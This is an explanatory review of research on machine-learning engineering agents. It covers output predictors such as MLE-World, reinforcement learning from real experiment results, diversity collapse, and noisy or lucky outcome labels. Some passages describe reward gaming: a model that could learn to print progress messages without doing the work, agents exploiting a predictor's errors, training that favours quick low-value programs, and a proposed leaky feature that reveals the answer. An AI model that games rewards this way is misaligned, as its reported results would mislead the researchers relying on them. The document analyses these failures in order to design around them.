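In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to predict what a machine learning program will print when it runs. To collect examples, they ran the AIDE agent on 17 MLE-bench competitions, with five models of 4 to 122 billion parameters writing the programs. After removing duplicates and unusable records, they had 497,056 programs. Of these, 52.3% had crashed and 7.0% had timed out or been interrupted, so keeping only clean runs would have discarded most of the data.

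The input, x, contains the program, the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. The target contains the type of error (if any), the printed output, the validation score and whether the program wrote a submission file. Training is ordinary SFT with the usual roles reversed, so the model reads the code and learns to write the output. (*Agent Learning via Early Experience* used a similar task to train the agent itself, while MLE-World is a separate model that advises one.)

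Larger models wrote about three quarters of the programs, but the text that MLE-World learns to produce came from running the programs. The larger models influenced only which programs it saw, so this isn't teacher data in the usual sense.

### How often the predictions were right

Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 competitions. Another language model judged whether the predicted and real outputs matched. For a crash, both outputs had to indicate the same repair, and for a clean run, the final scores had to be within 15% of each other. The model's judgments matched human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases.

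| Method | Output matches | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| Copying the record of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 55.6% |
| Guessing the usual score for the task | – | 55.2% |

The two prompted models are much larger than MLE-World, but they had seen no results from these competitions. Guessing the usual score for each task easily beats both of them, so part of MLE-World's advantage comes from having learned those usual scores. Its error predictions are more impressive, because a one-line difference between programs can change the error, so copying a similar program's record rarely gives the right one.

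MLE-World identified all 161 syntax errors, which are visible in the code. It matched the output of only 46.1% of programs that timed out or were interrupted, because it has to estimate how long training will take. Experiment 12 on the leaves ran out of time, so it would be hard to predict.

### When to run the experiment anyway

MLE-World's first output is one of 82 labels, 81 for types of error and one for no error. The probability that it gives to the most likely label, c, serves as its confidence:

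p_max = max_c p(c | x)

If p_max is below a threshold, the scaffold runs the program. Otherwise, the agent continues with the predicted output as if it were real. Suppose MLE-World gives experiment 10 a 45% chance of running without an error and a smaller chance of each type of crash. Then p_max is 45%, which is below the 50% threshold for predicted successes, so the scaffold would run the experiment.

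The threshold is higher for predicted failures, at 56% or 83% depending on the search method. Predicted failures are quick to check, typically taking about 3 seconds to run, compared with 115 seconds for predicted successes. Regardless of the thresholds, the scaffold always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best and never runs one that MLE-World predicts will time out.

The rule about new bests probably triggers most of the long runs, because on the held-out programs the 50% threshold alone would have skipped 99.6% of the running time of predicted successes. MLE-World's confidence refers to the type of outcome, not the score. High confidence that a program will run therefore doesn't mean that the model can predict whether it will beat the baseline, although its score predictions were also more accurate when its confidence was high.

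### What it added to search

Ko and colleagues then ran AIDE for twelve hours on each of the 17 competitions, with Qwen3.5-9B writing the code, and repeated this three times. The ordinary agent wrote one program at a time and ran it. The guided agents wrote four programs, read their predicted outputs, and either chose one of the four or built a new one from them. The scores below are average percentiles on the human leaderboards.

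| Method | Score without gate | Score with gate | Hours running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 45.4 | – | 9.9 |
| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 5.7 |
| Compare programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 5.1 |
| Combine four programs into a new one | 47.5 | 52.1 | 4.8 |
| Pick the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 6.0 |
| Add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score | 52.1 | 51.1 | 6.2 |

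The guided agents' hours are for runs with the gate. The bonus in the last row favours programs for which MLE-World's predictions are less certain, in case those predictions are too low.

Every guided agent scored higher than the ordinary one, but most of the differences are uncertain. Without the gate, only the method with the bonus gained clearly more than its standard error (6.7 points, against 2.5). The best result, 55.4, is the highest of ten noisy averages. The time saving is more reliable, since the gate cut every method's running time by 30% to 40%. These figures don't include the computing needed to run the half a million training programs, so MLE-World makes most sense for a group that already has the logs or will reuse the predictor many times.

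### Avoiding crashes and ranking ideas

A predictor can help by avoiding programs that crash or by picking the best of those that work. Ko and colleagues separated these two effects by returning to 153 points in earlier searches. At each point the agent wrote four programs, and the researchers ran all four to see what each way of choosing would have achieved.

| How the program is chosen | Average percentile | Valid submissions |
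|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.9 | 26.1% |
| At random from those predicted to work | 16.4 | 41.9% |
| Best predicted score among those | 17.1 | 42.5% |
| Best real validation score | 19.8 | 47.1% |

Avoiding predicted crashes added 5.5 points. Ranking the remaining programs added 0.7, with a standard error of 0.8, so it may have added nothing. Better ranking could have gained little, because even ranking by the real scores added only another 2.7 points. In 80 of the 153 cases, MLE-World predicted that none of the four programs would work, and the scaffold chose the one least likely to crash.

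On the leaf task, a predictor like this might have prevented several of the four crashes, even if it couldn't tell that experiment 11 would beat experiment 4. It would be less useful to a stronger programmer, whose programs would crash less often.

### Comparing programs that work

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared only programs that ran without crashing. It drew 18,438 pairs from 895 working solutions to 26 tasks. For each pair, a model read both programs and a report on the data, then predicted which program had scored higher. Without training on the logs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 was right 58.8% of the time. Chance is 50%, and always choosing the more complex program gives 50.8%.

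The models were much weaker at ordering longer lists, with a rank correlation of about 0.23 between their order and the real one (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Still, Zheng and colleagues report that an agent using these predictions reached its results six times faster than the usual kind of agent and scored 6% higher.

Newer models do better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions on eight tasks, and five models then predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real changes shared about half their variation. Under a simple statistical model, its top-ranked idea would on average bring √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the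 best idea available.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on a competition with tabular data and 0.02 on a leaf classification competition.

These figures may overstate how well the models would rank an agent's own ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes sound plausible but make the score worse, and an agent trying to improve its score would propose fewer of those. On the other hand, they ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent prediction errors come from random variation in the scores.

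### Small experiments before large ones

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice inside a working agent, again without training on logs. At each step the agent wrote 15 programs. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, then compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The test covered 20 research tasks, scored on a scale where 1 equals the best published result.

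Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684 after 24 hours, and the tournament raised it to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 in a second version, where the model could spend five minutes on small trial experiments before choosing. Running every program and taking the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, ignoring the extra time needed. Reading the programs therefore achieved about 42% of the possible gain over random choice, and adding the trials increased this to 70%. Both versions took about 15 hours to match the score that random choice reached in 24.

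Foster and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. Three leading models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading the pair, while GPT-5 reached 79% with five-minute trials and 84% with four hours. The leaf agent may learn more from training briefly with and without duplicate photographs than from reasoning at length about whether to remove them.

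### Logs in the prompt

Predictions also improved when the model could see more of the earlier programs and their scores. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,653 experiments, mostly changes to how language models are trained, across nine settings. The researchers put past results into Claude Opus 5's prompt without training it. Results from the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, results from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

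They repeated the first test with 13 models in one setting. The weakest model with past results (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest model without them (0.62). A group with a few hundred logged experiments could therefore benefit from them without collecting the half a million that MLE-World used. Nobody has yet compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same logs and predictor.

Fine-tuning on a small log can even do harm. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, had 300 records of changes to training recipes and wanted Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ones. On ordinary language models, fine-tuning it to reproduce the recorded proposals made its own proposals worse on average, and using only the successful ones made them worse still. Putting all 300 records in its prompt made them better. (On another type of language model, fine-tuning made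 little difference.)

### New kinds of task

MLE-World's main test used new programs for competitions that were in its training data. Ko and colleagues also tested it on three competitions that were not. There, its predicted output matched the real output for 53.3% of programs, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among programs that had a score, only 44.7% of its predictions were within 5% of the real score. Most of the programs in this second test had failed, so it measures how well the model recognises errors more than how well it judges methods.

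It makes sense that knowledge of errors would carry over, since programs for different tasks load images and resize arrays in much the same way. Knowledge of which methods work is harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues give an example involving Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters during training. A simple program that averaged the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would help a model called Nanochat, because most such changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any past results, presumably from its general knowledge of training methods.

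### Is this research judgement?

Choosing an experiment takes more than predicting its score. A perfect predictor would have ranked experiment 10 on the leaves (74%) below experiment 5, which made no difference. But experiment 10 led to the best result in the log. An agent that ran only experiments it expected to score well would have stopped before experiment 11.

Foster and colleagues partly address this in their test on earlier runs. They label a program as better than another if it led to a higher score later in the search, even if its own score was lower. On that measure, experiment 10 gets credit for experiment 11. They acknowledge that this label has its own bias. The agents in those runs kept extending the programs with the best early scores, and seldom extended the others far enough to find out what they could lead to.

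A model can also be right that a bad idea will improve results. One task Bansal and colleagues used is predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge improvement, but the column probably reveals the answer, since a request with a known giver has presumably succeeded. A researcher would want to remove the column.

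### When the agent moves beyond the log

An agent that follows a predictor will tend to choose ideas that the predictor overrates. Suppose ten ideas for the leaf classifier would all have no effect, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten predictions will average about +4.6 points. The more ideas the agent proposes, the more overrated ideas will fill the top of its list.

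Training the agent on the predictions makes this worse, because the agent learns to propose more of whatever the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to training recipes, and GPT-6 Sol, with 100 real results in its prompt, predicted how well each change would work. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

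For example, GPT-6 Sol expected a particular change to the optimizer to help Nanochat, but the change made the model worse. The share of Nanochat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues periodically ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the real results to its prompt. This brought GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at the end of training to 61% and reduced the share of Nanochat proposals with the bad change to 8%. Running randomly chosen proposals instead produced a much weaker agent, probably because the new results were less likely to expose the predictor's worst mistakes.

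With these corrections and a total of 200 real experiments, the trained model's proposals for new tasks beat GPT-6 Sol's. The model learned to make better proposals from the log, even though simply copying the log's proposals had not helped. But the log had to keep growing, because the original 100 results gave too little information about the experiments the model had learned to propose.

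## What happens when agents are rewarded for measured results?

Running an experiment takes far more compute than predicting its result, but an agent rewarded for real results can't raise its reward by exploiting a predictor's errors. Several groups have therefore used reinforcement learning with rewards from real experiments. After this training, their agents usually write working code more often and score higher. There is much less evidence that the training improves an agent's best ideas, and in one experiment it narrowed a model's proposals to little more than two ideas.

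### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

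Suppose four runs on the leaf task end with accuracies of 86%, 82%, 80% and 80%. The mean is 82% and the standard deviation is about 2.4 points, so the advantages are +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8.

The full method also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be the probability of a piece of text under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

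minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the model gains nothing by making the text more than 20% likelier in one update.

Running the experiments makes this training slow. If each attempt in a group of N runs T programs that take c seconds each, the group needs N × T × c seconds of computing. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, programs for ordinary MLE-bench competitions took 196 seconds on average. At that rate, comparing eight attempts at one task, with 20 programs each, would need almost nine hours of computing.

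The rewards can also be too sparse, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

Even when the runs differ, each score reflects dozens of decisions, good and bad. With enough runs, the effect of a particular mistake should become detectable, because runs that contain it will tend to score lower. But a group that can do only a few runs can't rely on that.

### Fast programs and partial credit

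To save time, many reinforcement learning systems update the model as results come in, without waiting for the slowest programs. This favours programs that finish quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model this way on the competition about free-pizza requests. The model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64.

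They estimate how many results a program x contributes during a training period T as

n_x ≈ π(x) T / Δt_x

where π(x) is the probability that the model writes x and Δt_x is the program's running time. Suppose the leaf agent is equally likely to write a linear classifier that trains in one minute and a network that trains in an hour. The formula then gives 60 results from the classifier for every one from the network. A duration-aware update corrects for this by multiplying each result's effect on the model by its running time, so that Δt_x cancels out.

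The formula probably overstates the bias. A worker that starts a new program whenever it finishes one would eventually complete about as many networks as classifiers. But the classifiers' results arrive first and change the model before the networks finish, and slow programs are more likely to hit a time limit. On the pizza task, duration-aware updates led the model to a slower method that scored higher, although running times still tended to fall during training.

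Yang and colleagues also give partial credit to programs that fail. A frozen copy of the model adds print statements to each program to mark stages such as loading the data and training. A failed program gets −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completed. A working program gets its real score, usually between −1 and 1. They use a frozen copy because the model in training could learn to print the messages without completing the stages.

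With these rewards, getting a program to run at all adds about ten points, while raising a working program's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.3. At first, the model can therefore increase its reward much more by avoiding crashes than by finding better methods.

The trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold by an average of 22% across 12 Kaggle competitions. In a leaf classification competition, its error was 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude. But the rewards came from each competition's test set, and each result is the best test score among 128 final programs, so these are not held-out scores in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model for each competition, so the results don't show whether any copy would do better on a new competition.

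### Restarting from the middle of a log

An old log can also provide starting points for practice. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) first collected 10,000 runs by a GPT-4o-mini agent on nine machine learning tasks and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. It then took 10,000 intermediate states from those runs. From each state, the model wrote only the next action, and the system carried it out and gave a reward immediately, so the model never had to complete a whole run during training.

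An invalid action or an error earns −1. Running out of memory or time earns 0, as does an action that only inspects files. A successful change to the code earns

(m_new − m_old) / (m_best − m_start)

where m_old and m_new are the scores before and after the change, m_start is the baseline and m_best is the best human score. If the best human accuracy on the leaves were 95%, going from 74% to 86% would earn 12/15, or 0.8.

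After the same number of updates from the same starting model, agents trained on single steps improved the starting code by an average of 15.9% on ten new tasks, compared with 2.9% for agents trained on whole runs. The average gain rose with the number of training tasks, from close to zero before reinforcement learning to about 3% after training on three tasks, 6% after six and 16% after nine.

Results varied widely around the average. Two of the ten new tasks, one on denoising images and one on whales, account for nearly 80% of the total gain. On six others, the agent improved the starting code by less than 2%.

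The method also depends on what the old runs tried. GPT-4o-mini chose the steps that led to the saved states, so the model being trained practises continuing another model's research. If GPT-4o-mini never tried a pretrained network on the leaves, the new model would get no practice at fixing one.

### Making the experiments smaller

Zhou and colleagues trained on whole runs but made the tasks much faster. Their system, SandMLE, uses several language model agents to turn an existing competition into a new one with only 50 to 200 examples. A task about animal photographs might become one about road damage. One agent creates a hidden rule that links features of the images to the correct answers, and another writes code that generates images that fit it. Cutting down the original datasets would have been easier, but the old leaderboards would no longer have been a valid comparison.

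They made 848 training tasks from 60 competitions. Average running time per program fell from 196 seconds to 14, which would cut the nine hours in the earlier example to about 38 minutes.

They also gave partial credit, this time at the end of each run. The maximum reward is 1.0. A run earns up to 0.1 for the format of its reasoning, 0.3 for a valid submission, and up to 0.6 depending on how many performance thresholds it passes, from the median to a gold medal. Two runs that both miss a medal can therefore still earn different rewards for GRPO to compare.

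On the 22 competitions of MLE-Bench Lite, the gains were one to three competitions:

| Model | Medals before training | After copying 60 Claude runs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The models in the reinforcement learning column started without the Claude runs, so they learned from their own attempts. Chance could explain some of these differences. Results in other scaffolds were also mixed. In AIDE, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals before training and three after.

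The models trained with reinforcement learning did perform better than the fine-tuned ones when the scaffold changed. On MLE-Dojo, another set of Kaggle competitions, the original 30-billion-parameter model made valid submissions on 71.0% of tasks when it used that benchmark's own scaffold. The figure was only 17.7% after fine-tuning on the Claude runs, and 83.9% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used only sixty runs, but the drop still suggests that a model can learn the format of a teacher's logs at the expense of more general skills.

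Small tasks also leave out part of the job. Zhou and colleagues stopped any program after 90 seconds during training, so the model got no practice at deciding whether an idea was worth running for six hours. A method that works best on 150 examples may also do badly on a million.

### A reward between one result and the next

Du and colleagues kept full-sized competitions but updated MLExpert before its runs had finished. They divide each run into windows. A window contains everything the model does after one experiment's result up to the next result, and all of it shares one reward:

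| What the experiment produces | Reward |
|---|---|
| An error the model caused | −1.0 |
| No error, but no submission that can be scored | −0.6 |
| A valid submission below the medal threshold | −0.4 + T |
| A bronze or silver medal | 1.0 + T |
| A gold medal | 2.0 + T |

T is +0.2 if the score is better than the last valid submission's, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if it is the same or there is no earlier submission. Unlike GRPO, the method uses these rewards directly, without comparing them with a group average.

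The leaf log shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose that 86% would win a bronze medal, that every finished experiment produces a valid submission, and that the agent goes back to the baseline code after each failed change. Experiments 3 and 8 to 11 would then get these weights:

| Experiment | Whole run (GRPO) | Single step (ML-Agent) | Window (MLExpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Learning rate ten times higher, 62% | +1.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
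| 8. Pretrained network, crash | +1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 9. Images resized, crash | +1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10. Output layer replaced, 74% | +1.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 11. Learning rate lowered, 86% | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

The whole-run reward encourages the bad learning rate along with everything else. The other two methods discourage it, but they also discourage experiments 8 to 10, which the agent needed to reach experiment 11. ML-Agent's reward ranks the poor result in experiment 3 below a crash. MLExpert's reward avoids this because a valid submission always earns more than an error.

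MLExpert's reward has a different weakness on hard tasks. An improvement that still falls short of a medal earns −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, so training makes the actions that produced it slightly less likely. If a model never reaches the medal threshold, training only discourages some actions more than others.

A long run can span several updates, so an older version of the model may have written some of the text. Du and colleagues correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the current model and the version that wrote it. They give more weight to tokens that have become more likely, less to those that have become less likely, and none to those whose probability has changed too much. Updating during runs also reduced the share of time the training computers spent waiting for new data, to 39% from 88% under GRPO.

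Du and colleagues compared several methods, all starting from the model that had already learned from trimmed teacher logs:

| Further training | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| None | 62.1% |
| GRPO on whole runs | 56.1% |
| Another whole-run method, based on PPO | 60.6% |
| Windows, without T | 66.7% |
| Windows, without the correction for older text | 65.2% |
| Full method | 72.7% |

Neither whole-run method helped. The full method gained 10.6 points, which equals between two and three competitions. This gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, but each figure comes from three evaluations, which don't show how much the result would change if Du and colleagues repeated the training.

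Over both training stages, MLExpert's score rose from 37.9% to 72.7%. Learning from other models' logs accounts for about 70% of the increase, and reinforcement learning on MLExpert's own runs accounts for the rest. In the same scaffold, GLM-5.3, a later version of its main teacher, also scored 72.7%. MLExpert also improved in a different scaffold, Claude Code, where the original model won medals in 42.4% of competitions and the final one in 69.7%.

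Reinforcement learning may mainly have helped MLExpert keep improving a solution. In a competition on identifying birds from recordings, the models from before and after reinforcement learning started with similar scores, 0.60 and 0.58. The earlier model finished at 0.88, while the later one changed methods several times and finished at 0.964. Du and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

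### When a model learns two ideas

The best evidence on research ideas, as opposed to whole solutions, comes from Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose ideas in words. A separate system turned each idea into code and ran it, and only Qwen learned from the results.

The experiments used two tasks. In the post-training task, each idea had to improve a program that uses GRPO to teach a small model mathematics. The baseline program reached 48.0% accuracy, and the reward was the accuracy with the new idea. In the pretraining task, each idea had to lower the loss, or prediction error, that a small language model reached in 25 minutes of training, and the reward was 1/loss. On both tasks, an idea whose code failed earned a reward of zero.

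The training took a lot of compute. Each round on the first task tested 256 ideas, using 256 GPUs at once, and each round on the second tested 128 ideas, using 1,024 GPUs.

The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds of post-training ideas and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds of pretraining ideas. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend.

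Even the higher average on the first task is well below the baseline's 0.480, because failed code counts as zero. If the ideas that worked averaged 0.45 accuracy throughout, an increase in their share from 56% to 76% would explain the whole gain. The model may mostly have learned to propose ideas that were easy to code.

Its proposals also became much less varied, which is known as diversity collapse. At the start of the pretraining task, 51 of 128 proposals either replaced a normalisation layer with a similar kind or averaged the model's parameters over recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 proposals were one of these two simple ideas.

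A weak preference can produce this result. The odds that a proposal was one of the two ideas rose from 51:77 to 119:9, a twentyfold increase, but over 68 rounds that takes an average increase of only 4.5% per round.

The model also wrote shorter reasoning before each idea. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning were the least likely to run, probably because they were more complicated. Shorter reasoning therefore earned higher rewards on average.

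### Why the average favours safe ideas

Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold one scores 0.90 one time in ten and otherwise fails and scores 0. The averages are 0.50 and 0.09, so a model that maximises its average reward will learn to propose the safe idea.

GRPO rewards a rare success heavily, but the penalties for failed attempts can outweigh that reward. Suppose a group has ten safe ideas and ten bold ones, and only one bold idea succeeds. If the mean reward is 0.295 and the standard deviation is 0.28, the success gets an advantage of +2.2, each safe idea gets +0.7, and each of the nine bold failures gets −1.1. The advantages total −7.3 for the bold ideas and +7.3 for the safe ones. Unless the model can predict which bold idea will work, it learns to avoid them all.

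A researcher would usually choose the bold ideas instead, because one good method is enough. In a batch of 128 bold ideas, the chance of at least one success is above 99.999%. A batch of 128 safe ideas never gets above 0.50.

The calculation also changes if the reward is for the best result in a run. An agent that tries ten bold ideas and keeps the best has a 65% chance of reaching 0.90, so its average is 0.59, which is higher than the safe idea's. With these numbers, bold ideas have the higher average in runs of eight or more experiments. This is an argument for rewarding whole runs, even though that also rewards the mistakes in them. Rewarding each experiment separately makes mistakes easier to identify but penalises most bold attempts.

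An idea may also score zero because its code failed to run, even if the idea is good. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude's ideas. A model that learns from such rewards may learn to favor ideas that the coding model can implement. Lin and colleagues' model, which learned mostly from predicted results, similarly converged on one optimizer change, so real experiments don't prevent collapse by themselves.

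Si and colleagues tried three changes on the post-training task. Adding earlier results to the prompt produced no clear early gain. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long, but the total reward didn't rise. A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the proposals varied but didn't improve rewards much. They stopped all three attempts early, so the changes might still work with more training or different settings.

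### Putting the log in the prompt

Si and colleagues also tried learning from results without changing the model. In each round of their search, they gave the model a log of earlier ideas and their scores. For some proposals, they listed ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants that combined their strengths. For the rest, they listed a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The variants made up half of the proposals at first and more in later rounds.

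With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this search found a post-training method that reached 69.4%, compared with the 48.0% baseline. The best student solution to the same assignment in a Stanford course reached 68.8%. Claude reached 69.4% with at most 150 ideas, while the reinforcement learning run tested about 10,000.

The two results are not directly comparable, because Claude is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B. In a separate test, the best of 50 Claude ideas reached 60.4% without any log in the prompt, so more than half of the improvement over the baseline may come from the choice of model. In a fairer test on the pretraining task, GPT-5 did clearly better when it could see earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas independently.

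The search also stalled early with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Sonnet found that removing two parts of GRPO helped in this setting, then spent its later rounds on variations of that finding without beating 69.4%. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas for longer. On the pretraining task, its best method cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with the human record of 2.1 minutes.

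Still, a search always has its best idea saved in the log, whereas reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to propose its best idea again.

### An 8-billion-parameter model in Scientist World

Lu and colleagues got a more encouraging result from the Scientist World logs. They trained Qwen3-8B in two stages to propose ideas for improving on published methods. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, each pairing a task with the reasoning and final idea from another model's attempt at it.

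The second stage was offline GRPO, so the model learned from 1,500 ideas that already had measured scores instead of proposing new ones during training. The method compared each idea with others for the same paper, then made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. For about half of the examples, the reward was the held-out score. The other examples counted half as much, and their reward was the held-out score minus a penalty if the idea had done better on the visible data.

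An earlier version of this stage multiplied the usual SFT loss by the advantage, giving each piece of text a loss of −A log π, and the model collapsed. When A is −1, the loss is log π, which falls without limit as π approaches zero. Cutting a rejected word's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.01% lowers it by another 2.3. The model could therefore always lower its loss by making bad ideas even less likely. Clipping fixed this because the loss stops falling once a probability has dropped by a set proportion from its value after SFT.

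To test the model, Lu and colleagues took one idea from each training stage for each of ten new papers. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented all 30 ideas, with instructions to follow them faithfully. The scores use the FNI scale, where 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is typical of leading models:

| Stage | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41 | 51 |
| After SFT | 84 | 63 |
| After offline GRPO | 106 | 90 |

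A test of ten papers with one idea each is very small. The median depends on the two middle scores, so a different idea for one or two papers could change it a lot. After SFT, the median doubled but the mean rose by less than a quarter. The scores also became more spread out with training, so the improvement was very uneven.

The results are also partly due to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that implemented the ideas. Ideas from the untrained model already scored 41, which means a typical one beat the published method once GPT-5.6 Sol had implemented it. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't develop an idea of its own in any of the 30 runs, so they don't show whether the small model's ideas improved its results or made them worse.

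### Why the two experiments came out differently

The results conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues measured the score of a typical idea, which also improved in Si and colleagues' experiment. Si and colleagues' unfavorable results concerned the best of 128 or 256 ideas and the variety among them. Lu and colleagues could not have measured either, because they had only one idea per paper.

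There are also good reasons to expect less collapse in Scientist World. Si and colleagues trained on one task at a time, always with the same prompt, so the model could memorise an answer that worked instead of learning how to have ideas. A model in Scientist World trains on many papers, and an answer like changing a normalisation layer won't help with most of them, so it has to read the task. This explanation fits the results from ML-Agent, where gains on new tasks grew with the number of training tasks. But ML-Agent used only nine tasks and did not report whether the proposals became more varied.

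The source of the ideas also matters. Qwen3-30B learned from its own proposals, so each round started with the kinds of ideas that the previous round had made more common. Qwen3-8B made a single pass through a fixed set of other models' ideas, so its training examples could not become narrower as it learned. The clipping also kept it close to where it had started.

Those ideas also came mostly from stronger models, so both stages used teacher data. Qwen3-8B could learn from the scores which of its teachers' ideas were good, which it couldn't learn by copying them, but it didn't have to find any good ideas itself. Qwen3-30B had to find its own, and when it had no better ideas to discover, the easiest way to raise its reward was to repeat the reliable ones.

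How failures were treated may also explain part of the difference. In Si and colleagues' experiment, an idea that was too hard to code scored zero and lowered the average for similar ideas. All 1,500 ideas in the Scientist World set had measured results, so the training penalised ideas mainly for scoring badly and much less for being hard to implement.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are needed to distinguish these explanations. The most useful experiment would repeat Si and colleagues' training on a few hundred Scientist World tasks, with the model learning from its own ideas, and then sample many ideas for each new paper. If the best of those ideas improved along with the average, training on many tasks would be a plausible way to counter diversity collapse. If only the average improved, the trained model would be a more dependable assistant but no more likely to make a discovery.

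## What if the outcome labels are noisy, gamed or missing?

Most of these training methods, except plain imitation, need a way to tell good runs from bad ones. But a good score can come from luck or cheating, and much research produces no score.

### Lucky results

Suppose 10% of the changes an agent tries help. A test passes 80% of the changes that help and, by luck, 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 changes, 80 that help and 90 that don't will pass. If a filter keeps everything that passes, only 80 of the 170 changes in the training data, or 47%, are improvements.

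If those 170 changes are tested again independently, about 64 of the real improvements and 9 of the useless changes pass both times, which raises the share of real improvements to 88%. The second test adds only 17% to the number of runs, but it also rejects 16 real improvements.

The same tests work much less well when good ideas are rare. If only 1% of changes help, 7% of the changes that pass one test are real improvements, and 39% of those that pass two. Good ideas are often this rare in research tasks, because other people have already found the easy improvements.

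The two tests also have to be independent. If the leaf agent repeats experiment 6 with a new random seed, it removes one source of luck but keeps the same validation photographs. If half of the 90 useless changes passed because they happened to suit those photographs, those 45 will pass again, and the repeat will raise the share of real improvements only to about 57%.

Random errors do limited harm. Even one test raised the share of real improvements in a set from 10% to 47%, and in reinforcement learning, random errors in the rewards tend to cancel out over many runs. Errors that favour a particular kind of change are worse, because training reinforces that kind of change. Suppose a change has to gain two points to pass. A useless change passes about 2% of the time if its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 25% of the time if the standard deviation is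 3 points. A model trained on the changes that passed would learn to propose changes with unstable scores.

### The best of many attempts

Agents usually submit the best of their experiments, and this adds a bias of its own. Suppose the leaf agent has 400 validation photographs. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 percentage points

If the agent tries 25 changes that make no difference, and the resulting models' errors are independent, the best one will still look about 3.9 points better than the baseline on average, or about 6.5 points better if the agent tries 1,000. The bias is usually smaller in practice, because similar models get the same photographs wrong.

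A filter that compares runs by their best validation score will favour runs with more experiments, even if the agent learned nothing from them. A model trained on the selected runs could learn to launch large sweeps instead of thinking about its results.

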